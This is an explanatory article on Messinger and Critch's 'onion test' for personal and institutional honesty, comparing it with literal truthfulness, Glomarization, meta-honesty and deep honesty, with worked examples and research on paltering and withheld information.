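# The Onion Test for Honesty

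## What does the onion test ask of a person or an organisation?

The onion test is a rule of thumb for honesty. It lets a person or an organisation keep things private, provided that what they show does not mislead anyone about what they keep back. The onion's layers represent stages in getting to know a person or an organisation. Strangers and newcomers see the outer layers, and people who grow closer to the person or rise through the organisation see the inner ones.

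Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch set out the rule in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, which credits Critch with the idea. The post appeared on 27 September 2022 (LessWrong, 2022) on LessWrong, a community blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. It also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

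Critch trained as a mathematician. By Critch's own account, the main job from spring 2022 was running Encultured AI, a start-up that Tech Policy Press' *Andrew Critch* profile describes as a small video game company with a focus on AI. Critch also spent about one day a week on research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Messinger joined the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in May 2022 to work on outreach to high schools and on "epistemics", meaning how well the community reasons. The team also helps people with their problems, which it could not do without keeping some information private. In the months before Messinger arrived, it handled 101 cases, including 25 about the media and 18 about problems between people, according to CEA's *Updates from Community Health for Q4 2021 & Q1 2022*.

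The post's title originally had "integrity" in place of "honesty", and its web address still does. A closing note attributes the change to clarification. One commenter had suggested renaming the post, arguing that the idea described honesty better than integrity. That seems right, because integrity would also depend on whether what someone hides is decent, which the test doesn't assess. Someone who warns new acquaintances that they make fun of people behind their backs is being honest with them, but is still unpleasant to be around.

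### The rule and its examples

Messinger and Critch write that you pass the onion test if "each layer hides but does not mislead about the information hidden within." They also write that people who get to know you better, or who rise in your organisation, may find out new things but "should not be shocked by the types of ..." If someone is shocked, the fault is in how you built the outer layers.

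These two wordings set slightly different requirements. A person who says nothing about a subject has arguably misled no one about it, but can still leave a friend badly shocked later. As one reader pointed out under the post, the line about shock seems to create a duty to tell people something, whereas a ban on misleading alone might leave them with whatever they already assumed. The duty is light, though, because it covers only the general type of information that is hidden, and the details can stay private permanently.

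The first pair of examples is about health. In one, someone tells acquaintances, "I usually treat my health information as private," and a closer friend later learns that this person has gout and diabetes. This passes the test because the friend, who may not have guessed at gout, had fair warning that there were medical facts to learn and that the person's silence about them was not evidence of good or bad health.

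If the speaker says the same words about health but the closer friend discovers that they deal cocaine, the speaker fails the test, even though the remark about health was true. A listener who hears that one subject is off limits will tend to assume that other subjects are more or less open, and here that assumption is badly wrong. In the post, the dealer apologises for not mentioning that they are also private about illegal activities. The apology is a joke, but it contains the warning that was missing. (Some readers found the example strange, since hardly anybody expects a dealer to announce the trade.) No form of words is safe in itself, because the same sentence, "I keep my health private", is adequate cover for diabetes but not for anything outside medicine.

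In the other pair, someone asks whether it is all right to take notes on a conversation, then mocks each point in a group chat with twelve people, some of whom know the person being mocked. The request was accurate but incomplete. Most people assume that notes are for the note-taker's own memory or work, so the other person agreed to something quite different from what happened. Asking permission also made the arrangement look more considerate than usual.

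In the version that passes, the note-taker makes the same request but adds that they would like to share "unfiltered thoughts" with some colleagues later. The note-taker then tells them that Jake seems overconfident and thinks the new emphasis on wood-built buildings won't last. Jake might wince if he saw this, but he could hardly claim to be shocked, and he had the chance to say no.

The note-taking case that passes has a far milder inner layer as well as the added warning. It involves a single dry remark to colleagues, while the other involves running mockery in front of a dozen people. The same warning probably wouldn't have covered the group chat, because "some colleagues" does not suggest your own acquaintances, and "unfiltered" suggests bluntness more than mocking people for fun. A sincere warning can still understate what it is supposed to cover.

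### How an honest person ends up misleading people

Critch's part of the post explains why outer layers become misleading even when nobody lies. It starts with social friction, the minor unpleasantness that follows from saying things that put other people off. Someone mentions an illness or a harsh opinion, the conversation turns awkward, and next time they leave it out. An organisation removes a paragraph from its website because it drew complaints. Each omission is reasonable, but over the years the outer layers lose whatever might offend, and what Critch calls the "more pungent" information remains only in the inner layers.

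People who hear nothing about your health usually assume that you are fine. If you are not, your outer layer has given them a false belief without containing a false statement. When someone gets to know you better and finds out, the discovery does more damage than the fact alone would have done, because they start to wonder what else you are hiding.

Critch offers no evidence that people read silence as good news, and economists have a well-known reason to expect the opposite. Anyone with good news would announce it, so a missing fact should look like bad news. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* notes that considerable empirical research challenges this prediction, which helps Critch's case. However, the paper also predicts that people will react worse to an omission in a conversation than in a traditional disclosure, because people in conversation routinely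 work out what the speaker has left unsaid and why. If that is right, omissions give false comfort mostly on websites and in brochures, because a listener face to face may already be suspicious.

Critch's remedy, useful in either case, is the signpost, a statement in the outer layer about what kind of information lies further in. A trusting listener who hears "I generally keep my health information private" has reason to stop counting silence as evidence of good health. A suspicious listener has reason to limit their suspicion somewhat, because they now know which subject the speaker avoids and that the speaker does so habitually. Neither listener learns anything about the illness itself. Critch argues that if everyone did this, society in general would become "more trustworthy and navigable."

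Signposts take effort, as Critch admits, and wording them so that they do not alarm people needlessly takes even more. The post does not dwell on a further problem, which is that signposts are slightly uncomfortable to say, so people will be tempted to leave them out for the same reason they left out the offensive facts. If an organisation puts a signpost on its website and then leaves the site to people whose job is to avoid complaints, the signpost will probably be gone within three years. Some secrets cannot have a signpost at all, because saying what kind of secret they are would give them away.

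### What the listener already expects

Whether you pass depends on what you conveyed, "explicitly and implicitly", and also on what other people expect. Messinger and Critch say that in a circle where it is normal to start group chats that mock people, nobody needs to mention one. The same silence can pass the test in one setting and fail it in another. A job applicant knows that the interviewer's notes will go to the rest of the hiring panel, and would find it odd if the interviewer asked for consent. A friend who talks about a divorce over coffee doesn't expect the listener to pass on what they said.

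This makes the test harder to apply than it looks, because you have to know what a person at the outer layer takes for granted, and that person may be a stranger. The post says the "illusion of transparency" makes this difficult. In psychology, the term means the tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what you are thinking or feeling. *The illusion of transparency* (1998) reports three sets of studies of it. Liars thought their lies were easier to detect than they were, and people who felt disgust thought it showed more than it did. The paper suggests that people start from their own vivid experience and don't adjust enough when they imagine someone else's view. LessWrong's *Illusion of transparency* page uses the term for a closely related mistake, thinking your words convey more than they do.

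Both mistakes lead people to fail the onion test without noticing. A manager who has little faith in a project may think the whole team can already see this, and so not mention that there are doubts. Or the manager may give a signpost, such as "we're still looking at options for next year", and think it clearly hints at redundancies, while the staff hear a remark about planning. Rereading the sentence will not reveal the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, writes in *Illusion of Transparency* that when we read our own writing, the intended meaning "falls easily into place" because we already know what we meant. The 1998 experiments tested lies and feelings in the moment, not what organisations hide for years, so they do not show how large the error would be there. It seems unlikely to be smaller, since insiders have had years to get used to what they know.

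### A way of life or a quick check

The two authors do not use the test in the same way, and the post keeps their accounts apart under their first names.

For Critch, the onion test is a complete practice with two parts. First, you give up lying altogether, which is possible only if you allow yourself plenty of privacy, and Critch rejects the view that privacy is worse than lies. Then, "going a bit further", you add the signposts so that you also avoid misleading people. Critch dates the practice to 2008 and writes, "since then, I've never told a lie." That fourteen-year record rests on Critch's own word, which nobody else can check, and it covers only not lying, which is the easier part. People generally know when they have told a lie, but they may never find out that they misled someone by leaving things out.

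When the post appeared, Messinger had used the idea for only a few months, in discussions of organisational strategy. Messinger valued it for marking off a middle ground between the ordinary fact that not everyone gets to know everything and pointing people in the wrong direction, along with the excuse that one misled them knowingly but did not actually lie. Messinger ran the test backwards, asking what on the inside would shock people if they found out, and then what one could do now so that it would not. This is less work than writing a signpost for every private item, and Messinger called it "a useful quick tool" as opposed to Critch's full orientation to honesty. Messinger saw tests like this one as pointers to things that often go wrong, not "referenda on your soul."

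The weakness of the backward check is that insiders have to guess what would shock an outsider, when the inner layer no longer shocks them. A later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates this difficulty. Writing as a manager of the Community Health team, Messinger explained that the team sometimes cannot give its full view of a case, or any view, because people have asked it to keep information confidential, sometimes including what the team itself did. Messinger also said that the team does not see pursuing justice as its mission. The comment doesn't mention the onion test, but Messinger gave the kind of signposts Critch describes by naming the type of information kept confidential and correcting a mistaken hope. Messinger was replying to forum users who had already been disappointed, however, and conceded that the team could probably explain itself better in public.

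### An invented case

The post's four examples are all about individuals, so this one is about an imaginary organisation, a dog shelter. It takes in 900 dogs a year and puts 60 of them to sleep. Of those, 40 are in great pain or dangerous, and 20 are healthy but die because the kennels are full.

The shelter's website shows dogs with their new families and leaves out the rest. The photographs are all genuine, but most visitors conclude that every dog finds a home. Volunteers learn otherwise on their first weekend, when the manager tells them that the shelter puts some dogs to sleep and that a vet examines each one for pain or aggression. Only the staff and trustees know about the twenty.

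If a new volunteer is shocked on that first weekend, the website has failed the test. Suppose the volunteer gets over it, joins the staff two years later and learns from the files that healthy dogs were put down too. The manager never said anything false, since the vet did examine every dog. But the talk of pain and aggression led the volunteer to believe that only sick or dangerous dogs died, and the deaths of healthy dogs are a different type of fact. The shelter has failed again, one layer further in, and probably more painfully, because the volunteer thought they had already heard the worst.

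To pass, the shelter could write on its website that it cannot find a home for every dog, that it puts some to sleep, occasionally for lack of room, and that it does not discuss individual animals. It could tell volunteers how the vet and the manager make these decisions, and that only staff and trustees see the yearly figures. The files would still hold details that volunteers didn't know, but no kind of fact that would be new to them. The sentence about lack of room would cost the shelter some donations, which is very likely why nobody had put it on the website before.

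## How does it differ from never lying, refusing to answer or telling everything?

In Moneypenny's *Authenticity matters… but openness and honesty matters more*, a department manager recalls a worried employee asking about layoffs when the company was discussing them and had told its managers to keep quiet. The manager had only a few seconds to respond, whereas the shelter could take weeks to word its website. "No" would have been untrue, and declining to answer would have amounted to a yes, presumably because this manager had always answered questions before.

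The workplace adviser Alison Green, writing for VICE, gives three reasons for this silence: employers fear a panic in which the people they want to keep also leave, plans can change, and a manager may not know the answer. Green doesn't call this fair, and she warns readers not to rely on "no, our jobs are safe", because some people hear it and lose their jobs days later.

Suppose the manager knows in January that the company will cut eight of its forty jobs in March. The onion test lets the manager keep the plan private, but not leave the employee thinking there is nothing to know. This is easier if the manager told every new employee in their first week, "I don't discuss staffing plans before the company announces them, whether or not there are any, so don't take my silence as good news." Repeating that in January would reveal little. Other rules of honesty lead to different answers.

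### Never saying anything false

Literal truthfulness means never saying what you believe to be false. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky calls it the wizard's code, after the wizards in Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who may keep the truth to themselves but never speak falsely. The code still allows jokes and quotations, since nobody is left believing the speaker meant them.

The code forbids the manager from saying "No" but permits "We've just had our best quarter in three years," if that is true. The employee may then go home reassured and sign a lease.

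Yudkowsky values the code because it makes a person's word easier to believe, and because checking each sentence trains you to notice your own half-truths. But the code favours people who think fast. Someone having a horrible day has to answer "How are you?" with "Getting along" instead of "Fine", and not everyone can think of that in time, so Yudkowsky never urged the code on others. Other people may not appreciate the effort either. Yudkowsky quotes the abstract of *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 people. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while their listeners often thought the opposite.

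Zack Davis's *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019) raises a more serious objection, that rules against false statements miss most misleading speech because people seldom need an outright lie to mislead. Someone who asks "Is this literally true?" may be checking whether the audience will understand the statement in a true sense, or only whether some reading of it is true, and almost any statement passes the second check. Davis borrows an idea from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. If you forbid a system one bad strategy, it tends to move to the nearest one you have not forbidden. Likewise, people who want to mislead but have sworn off lying will drift towards selective reporting and false hints, and may take pride in their honesty.

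Davis's example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy. The institute announces that "a sudden fissure may appear" after heavy use, and that it cannot rule out some unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines the scientist who drafted this checking whether each sentence is literally true and finding that it is, despite having test results that show the alloy beats steel in every respect.

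This technique is called paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as actively using truthful statements to give a misleading impression. The paper describes a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Claire will naturally assume that some of the other nine could do the job. The manager's remark about the best quarter misleads in the same way.

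Davis is right that the wizard's code permits this remark and the onion test does not. But Davis also grants that the code does some good, since an enemy limited to choosing among true facts can do less damage than one who can invent them. The code is also easier to apply. The manager can tell at once whether "best quarter in three years" is true, but can't tell whether it misleads without knowing what the employee will conclude from it.

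### Refusing to confirm or deny

Glomarization means answering "I can neither confirm nor deny" whether or not there is anything to hide. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the office that helps settle disputes over US freedom of information requests, traces the name to the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used in 1974 to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine. Howard Hughes provided a cover story that the ship was collecting minerals from the seabed. After the press exposed the operation in 1975, a journalist requested the records, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that they existed. A Glomar response conceals whether a document exists, which an agency would reveal by withholding it in the ordinary way.

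Refusing to confirm or deny that a file exists protects the secret only if an agency gives the same answer when there is no file. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) considers requests for investigation files on named people. If an agency answers the first nine with "no records" and then refuses to confirm or deny on the tenth, it reveals to the tenth requester that there is a file.

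A Glomarizing manager must refuse to discuss layoffs every January, even in years when nobody's job is at risk and the manager could truthfully say so. This is hard on an employee with a mortgage, who would be reassured by a "no".

Yudkowsky thinks you can't use Glomarization for everything in your life. If you would refuse to say what you did last night when you were hiding a fugitive, you must also refuse when you were just watching television, and soon you can't answer anything. It can work for a narrow subject on which people expect refusals, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons. Layoffs are probably a narrow enough subject.

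*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* (2020) suggests getting round the problem by attaching an "or" to ordinary answers. The manager would say, "Either we have no layoffs planned or I don't want to tell you." Several commenters disliked the idea, and one pointed out that such a reply invites suspicion and office gossip. Plain refusals can also damage relationships. *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020) reports eight experiments in which answering a question with another question did significantly less interpersonal harm than openly declining to answer. "Why, what have you heard?" might therefore be received better than a refusal, but it could easily be worse by the standard of the onion test, since the employee may leave without noticing that the manager never answered.

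### Being honest about when you would lie

Yudkowsky would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in the attic, so he wanted a rule that acknowledged this. Under meta-honesty, you are at least as honest as an unusually honest person. You also never lie about the circumstances in which you would lie, and you give a frank and accurate picture of them to anyone who asks. Yudkowsky stresses that this does not make lying acceptable so long as you would admit to it if asked. Under meta-honesty, you should also be willing to defend every exception in public, even to someone who has never heard of the code.

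The manager's answer depends on whether an unusually honest person would lie about layoffs. Yudkowsky would lie to a friend to protect a fugitive marijuana seller, but not to hide a secret date, where "Sorry, I can't tell you where I was last night" would be enough. Layoffs seem more like the date, because a leak would lead some employees to resign, which is bad, but wouldn't send anyone to prison. So the manager should probably refuse to answer, which would be as awkward as any other refusal.

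Meta-honesty would also have let the employee ask the year before, "Would you ever lie to us about layoffs?" and rely on the answer. By January it is too late to ask, because the code bars people from using hypothetical questions to extract facts. One reply Yudkowsky suggests is "That question sounds too object-level," meaning too close to what actually happened.

If the manager concluded that an unusually honest person would lie here, meta-honesty would allow a flat "No" to an employee who had never asked about the manager's policy, but the onion test would not. A signpost also reaches people who don't think to ask, and most people don't. In *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025), someone who had followed the code for four years could recall only one fairly important occasion when anyone seriously asked, unprompted, when they would lie. The practice had made the writer more honest,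 mostly by breaking small habits such as inventing excuses for being late. But it took constant attention and was never very useful outside the writer's circle in the San Francisco Bay Area. The writer would have paid less than a thousand dollars for all the benefits they knew of.

### Explaining what you actually believe

*Deep Honesty* (2024), a post by three anonymous authors, criticizes people who avoid lies but still choose which truths to tell for their effect on the listener, which it calls shallow honesty. Deep honesty means explaining what you believe and trusting other people to decide how to respond, rather than "managing the other party's reactions for them."

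Keeping information from staff to prevent panic is a clear case of managing reactions, so deep honesty favours telling them. The authors argue that other people always know things you don't, and can use your information in ways you would not have foreseen. Here, two people in the department may have been hoping for a payoff so they could retire early, and the manager will not find this out by saying nothing.

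The manager might also be fired for telling them. The authors accept that deep honesty is sometimes very risky, and they don't ask anyone to practise it everywhere or to tell people everything. When you can't be open about a subject, they suggest saying so, for instance by telling people that you are "steering around a topic you don't want to get into." This is almost a signpost, and in January the manager could say the same sentence under either rule.

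They come apart when there is nothing to hide. Suppose the manager wants the staff to accept a new night shift and presents only the arguments in favour. If everyone recognises a sales pitch, this passes the onion test, but a deeply honest manager would mention their own doubts. The authors give a similar example about AI, in which someone looks for whichever message makes people most worried about its risks instead of the one that best explains their own concerns. (Whether hiding such beliefs amounts to lying is a separate dispute.)

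### Why a signpost has to be a habit

A signpost can reveal the information it is meant to keep private. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people are ill. All 100 say "I keep my health private", and so do 90 of the 900 healthy people. A listener who hears someone say this should raise their estimate of the chance that the speaker is ill from 10% to about 53% (100 of 190), and can conclude that anyone who doesn't say it is healthy.

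If all 1,000 people say it, the chance that a speaker is ill stays at 10%, because the sentence no longer separates the ill from the healthy. If everyone who is ill and half of the healthy people say it, the chance is about 18%, so the habit helps a good deal even when only some healthy people adopt it.

One reader, reviewing Messinger and Critch's post for LessWrong's Best of 2022 collection, counted it slightly against the onion test that passing consistently takes "the same kind of comparison to alternate worlds as glomarization." The arithmetic supports this. Before you say that your health is private, you have to ask whether you would say it if you were well. The manager has to ask the same about a year without layoffs, and so can't say "none planned" in good years. A signpost that gives the secret away has not misled anyone about the people who are ill, so it need not fail the onion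 test. But it fails to keep their health private, and it also puts the 90 healthy speakers under suspicion.

Some people try to limit how often they refuse to answer. *Glomarization FAQ* (2023), an anonymous writer's explanation of their personal policy of refusing to answer, gives the example of someone who robs banks on 1% of days. The writer suggests that this person needs to refuse to say what they did for only 2% of days, or 10% to be extra safe. But if the refusals at the 2% rate include every robbery, half of them conceal one, which should give the police reason to be suspicious. At the 10% rate, one refusal in ten conceals a robbery.

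Your consistency also protects you only with people who know about it. A new acquaintance has never heard you mention privacy while you were well, so they have to go by what people usually do. If healthy people rarely mention privacy, the acquaintance will suspect you are ill, however consistent you have been. The manager is in a better position because the staff can remember last January.

### When the existence of the secret is the secret

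Signposting information means admitting that it exists. In a comment on the LessWrong version, one reader used a surprise party for Alice to separate "private" information, which people may know exists, from "secret" information, whose existence you have to deny. If the party is private, you can tell Alice that you have something planned for her birthday but can't say more. If it is secret, you tell her that you have no plans, which the reader said fails the onion test. The reader saw a danger in confusing the two, because a signpost gives away half of a secret, and people will feel betrayed later if you treat everything as secret.

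The same reader called the lie to Alice meta-honest, and another commenter corrected this. A meta-honest person might well tell that lie, but it is still an ordinary lie. The person is being meta-honest when a friend asks, at some other time, whether they would lie to protect a surprise party and they say yes.

Lying to Alice about her surprise party clearly fails one wording of the onion test, because it misleads her about what you are hiding. It may pass the other wording, because everyone knows how surprise parties work, so she is unlikely to be shocked when she finds out that her friends hide this type of thing. Critch has given up lying altogether, so he would rule out the lie whatever Alice expects.

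In the post, Messinger guesses that Glomarizing is sometimes not enough, and that people who pay too much attention to integrity will give away that they have secrets unless they are very skilled. If someone chats freely about other weekends but chooses each word carefully when Alice asks about this one, she can probably tell that they have a secret.

Infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread, are a more serious case of the problem. When a reader of Messinger and Critch's post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how the test applied to infohazards, someone suggested two signposts. One was to say that you keep back anything you think would harm the world if more people knew it. The other was "by default, I won't tell you things I think will make you worse off." Another forum user found both arrogant and patronising, and added that using them hides information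 without indicating what it might be like, which perhaps contradicts the onion model. This user admitted to disliking the whole concept of infohazards, but is right that both signposts give a motive for silence without giving the type of information. The second could cover a recipe for nerve gas or a spouse's affair. The charge of being patronising also fits the second better, since the speaker claims to know what is good for the listener.

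A better signpost would name a broad field before anyone has a particular secret to protect. A biologist could say, "I work on preventing epidemics, and I don't discuss weaknesses I find in our defences." People would then know what kind of thing is hidden, but not where to look or whether the biologist has found anything. OGIS notes that the CIA similarly lists ten subjects on its website, including covert relationships and its budget, on which it will neither confirm nor deny that records exist. The manager could widen "staffing plans" to "anything the company hasn't announced", which would also cover secret talks to sell the business.

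Sometimes naming even the general topic of a secret reveals too much, or the person asking will treat any refusal to answer as a yes. In these cases, the onion test shows only that a denial would mislead. It doesn't weigh that against the harm of revealing the secret, so it can't help someone hiding a fugitive in the attic decide what to tell the police. The cover story about seabed minerals fails the test, but saying that the secret concerned submarine salvage would have told the Soviet navy what the ship was for.

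## Can someone pass the test and still mislead?

Several readers of Messinger and Critch's post worried that a speaker could leave people with a false belief, as the CIA's cover story did, and still pass the test.

### When people expect the worst

Whether you pass the test depends partly on what other people expect, and one LessWrong commenter thought this made it far too easy. The commenter argued that anyone who shocks people can reply that "they should have known what they were getting into," and that even outright lies pass if outsiders are cynical enough to expect them.

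The commenter also described a case where the test seems too harsh. A gay man lives in a country that criminalises gay sex, and most people there would be shocked to learn he is gay. He therefore appears to fail the test, but the commenter saw nothing wrong with his silence. The commenter concluded that the test works only where people already agree about what is normal and what is right.

Changing "integrity" to "honesty" in the post's title helps with the case of the gay man, since he can fail a test of honesty without doing anything wrong. It doesn't help with the case of the cynics, because liars in particular should fail a test of honesty.

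The result can depend on whether "expectations" means what people actually expect or what they could reasonably expect. The gay man fails on the first reading, since his neighbours assume he is straight, but passes on the second, because they have no claim to a warning about something harmless. But the second reading lets the speaker decide what is reasonable, and a dishonest speaker will decide that everyone should have known. The first reading seems safer. It is hard on the gay man, but one can say openly that he is right to mislead his neighbours, and it gives everyone else fewer excuses.

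On this reading, cynicism excuses less than the commenter feared. Suppose tenants in a city assume that letting agents often lie, and an agent tells one of them that a damp flat is dry. The tenant doubts this but still thinks damp is a little less likely than before, which is why the agent said it. The lie has misled the tenant, even if learning the truth wouldn't shock them. A tenant new to the city may simply believe it.

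Someone replying on the authors' side said they put more effort into showing their inner layers to people they expect to deal with for a long time, and volunteer more when such a person's expectations seem to differ from their own. This is good advice for business partners and close friends, but not for the gay man, because the neighbours whose expectations differ most from his are the most dangerous ones to tell.

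His case also shows why shock is an unreliable measure of dishonesty. In one study in *Distrusted disclosures*, people's distrust of a transgender person averaged 4.12 when the disclosure was accidental and 3.04 when it was intentional, a difference Critch would predict. But distrust of an atheist after an accidental disclosure averaged only 2.51, so some of the distrust of the transgender person came from what people thought about being transgender. Distrust scores also don't measure the danger of arrest.

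### Misled, shocked or merely uninformed

One reader noticed that the line about shock demands more than not misleading people, and could not tell exactly which test the post proposed. Requiring signposts seems stricter still, since they help people form an explicit picture of what lies further in. The reader also asked how "shocked" differs from "upset" or "betrayed".

Suppose a new colleague assumes you have a degree because everyone else in the office has one. You don't, and you have never mentioned the subject. You haven't led the colleague to believe anything, but they may be surprised when they find out, and you gave no signpost.

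The reply was that misleading people and leaving them with their existing beliefs "end up pretty similar" if you don't distinguish strongly between acts and omissions and you have a good idea of what people believed to begin with, which is potentially the hardest part. Signposts could be as simple as saying that there is more to the story but this isn't the place for it.

This makes the wordings more consistent, but it has two drawbacks. Rogers and colleagues note that people generally treat a false statement as more serious than an omission, both legally and morally. And if omissions count for nearly as much as false statements, you become responsible for everything people wrongly assume about you. The colleague may think that you can drive and that you vote as they do. You can't correct every such belief, and you don't know about most of them.

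Shock could serve as a cutoff. You would correct an assumption if learning it was false would make the other person doubt the rest of what they know about you. This fits Critch's worry about people wondering what else you are hiding. It also answers the question about being upset, because a friend who knows you keep your health private and then learns you are dying will be very upset but has no reason to feel betrayed. The colleague probably wouldn't start doubting everything over a missing degree, unless the job required one.

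### What is wrong with the cocaine dealer?

The cocaine dealer in the post, who warns people only about health, drew complaints on both sites. One reader pointed out that dealing isn't a health matter, "except perhaps indirectly if you get high on your own supply." Another thought the harm of dealing was separate from openness and trust.

We can check this by replacing the cocaine with something harmless. Suppose the friend learns that the speaker writes romance novels under another name. The remark about health didn't cover this either, but the friend would probably be more amused than shocked. So the crime accounts for much of the shock in the original example. It can't account for all of it, because a friend of five years would also feel misled on discovering that the speaker has a wife in another city. The post would have done better to use that example, since it doesn't involve a crime.

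Readers suggested two replacements. In one, the speaker turns out to be addicted to prescription opioids. Addiction is a health matter, so the friend had fair warning, even if the news is alarming. In the other, the speaker has a sexually transmitted disease and doesn't tell sexual partners. The speaker may again have named the right type of information, but most people assume a partner would mention an infection, even if that partner keeps other things private. A general remark about health doesn't change that assumption, so the speaker fails the test.

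A "type" can also be too broad. "I keep my personal life private" covers the gout, the wife in another city and arguably the cocaine. The broader the type, the easier it is to pass and the less the listener learns. At the extreme, "I don't tell people everything" covers every possible secret but is useless as a warning, because everybody already knew it. The post doesn't specify how narrow a type has to be, but a reasonable minimum is that the warning should change what the listener would rely on.

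### The wealthy friend who won't discuss money

A speaker can be specific about the type of information they keep private and still mislead. The LessWrong reviewer who compared the test with Glomarization imagined someone saying, "I usually keep my financial state private." One listener might think the speaker is too poor to want to discuss money, while another might think they are rich and don't want to brag. The reviewer could imagine repeatedly paying for this person's dinner and being annoyed to learn that they were well off.

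Some invented numbers show how this happens. Before the remark, a listener thinks there is a 15% chance the speaker is struggling, a 70% chance they are about average and a 15% chance they are wealthy. The listener also assumes that 60% of struggling people would say they keep their finances private, but only 20% of everyone else would.

Out of 1,000 people, 90 of the 150 who are struggling say it, as do 140 of the 700 average people and 30 of the 150 wealthy ones, for a total of 260 speakers. Dividing the number of speakers in each group by 260 gives the listener's new estimates.

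| The speaker is | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 15% | about 35% |
| Average | 70% | about 54% |
| Wealthy | 15% | about 12% |

If the speaker is wealthy, a true and relevant signpost has made the listener's beliefs less accurate. The listener now thinks the speaker is more than twice as likely to be struggling, and slightly less likely to be wealthy, than before. The two wordings of the onion test therefore give different results. The listener knew the hidden information was about money, so its type should not shock them, but the outer layer misled them about its content.

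In the speaker's defence, the listener has reasoned correctly. If the assumptions are right, about 35% of the people who say this are struggling, so the listener's belief is accurate for the group and wrong only about this speaker. Almost any true remark will mislead somebody in this way, and a rule against ever doing so would also forbid a millionaire from driving an old car, because some people would infer that he isn't rich.

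But the wealthy speaker knows which way the listener is likely to be wrong, and can see the mistake when the listener reaches for the bill. Leaving it uncorrected once is forgivable. Accepting a fourth free dinner means profiting from a false belief the speaker helped create, and "I did say I was private about money" would be a poor excuse. The speaker can say "Let me get this one, I can easily afford it" without revealing how much they have.

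### Does admitting to a secret protect trust?

In arguing for signposts, Critch assumes that people trust someone who openly withholds information more than someone who turns out to have misled them. Experiments support parts of this argument, but they also suggest that openly withholding information has a drawback.

Silence does seem to mislead people. *Hiding a Flaw* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) notes that in earlier experiments with a single relevant fact, people with bad news often withheld it, and their counterparts remained too optimistic about what they hadn't been told.

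People also resent being misled once they find out. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each negotiate the sale of some land with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned to use the land commercially, which made it worth far more. When asked about this, some buyers told the truth, some lied and some paltered, saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Sellers who heard the truth would accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. When the sellers learned the buyer's real plan, their trust fell by about 1.9 points on a seven-point scale if the buyer had paltered and 2.2 if the buyer had lied. Their honesty ratings for palterers and liars did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

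A follow-up with 155 people online, who only imagined the sale, gave a similar result. Their trust in the buyer averaged 3.54 out of 7 after an honest answer, 2.54 after a palter and 2.18 after a lie. (Other researchers have questioned the data in several papers by Francesca Gino, one of the five authors. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the others report that Gino helped to collect data only for a preliminary survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know.)

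No buyer in either experiment openly refused to answer, for example by saying, "I don't discuss our plans for the land." The results therefore show that being caught misleading someone hurts the person who does it, which is half of Critch's case, but they don't show that an open refusal would have worked better.

Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School studied open refusals in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016). John describes the experiments in Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016). In one experiment, people chose between two dates. One admitted to very unattractive behaviour, such as frequently failing to tell partners about a sexually transmitted disease, while the other left some questions unanswered. The person who refused could be no worse than the one who confessed, but 64% preferred the one who confessed, according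 to Vedantam (2016).

In a hiring version of the experiment, two candidates were asked for their worst ever exam grade. One wrote "F" and the other declined to answer. PBS reports that 89% of participants chose the candidate with the F. They thought the candidate who declined was less trustworthy, even though they guessed that this candidate's worst grade was better than an F. That guess contradicted John's first suspicion that people were assuming the worst about the missing answer.

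The researchers also ran a game with real money, in which one player received $5 and could send any of it to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the partner decided how much to give back. Players sent less to partners who had refused to answer personal questions. People don't seem to foresee this reaction. Discover reports that when asked to imagine applying for a job, 70% would rather not answer a question about drug use, though those playing the employer preferred an applicant who admitted it.

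This is awkward for Critch, but the refusals differed importantly from signposts. John told the Harvard Gazette that the effect appears when people expect an answer, such as after a direct question, and that an interviewer won't notice if you fail to volunteer something. A signpost can come months before anyone asks. The experiments also compared refusing with confessing, whereas Critch compares giving a signpost with saying nothing and being found out later.

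Naming a subject you won't discuss can lead people to guess what you are hiding. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires*, ran eleven experiments with 4,383 people to study reactions to public figures, friends and others who declined to take sides on a political issue. People tended to assume the speaker secretly disagreed with the audience, so the same refusal made a speaker seem conservative in front of liberals and liberal in front of conservatives. In one experiment, 401 people read about a businessman asked by a reporter whether American football players should be free to kneel during the national anthem. Their trust in him averaged 3.48 out of 7 when he said he couldn't take a side, and 5.39 when he openly disagreed with his audience.

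The distrust appeared only when staying out of it looked strategic. A signpost that someone uses with every audience, long before the question comes up, may therefore draw less distrust, because it looks less like a way of dodging the question. To test this, researchers would need to compare trust in people who said nothing, people who gave an early signpost and people who confessed, both before and after the secret came out.

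Organisations may have even less reason than individuals to volunteer a signpost. Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* contrasts the research on individuals with a study in which businesses that stayed silent got the benefit of the doubt. If that is typical, a company that signposts what it is withholding is penalised immediately, when silence would have hurt it only if someone found out.

### Declaring the test in advance

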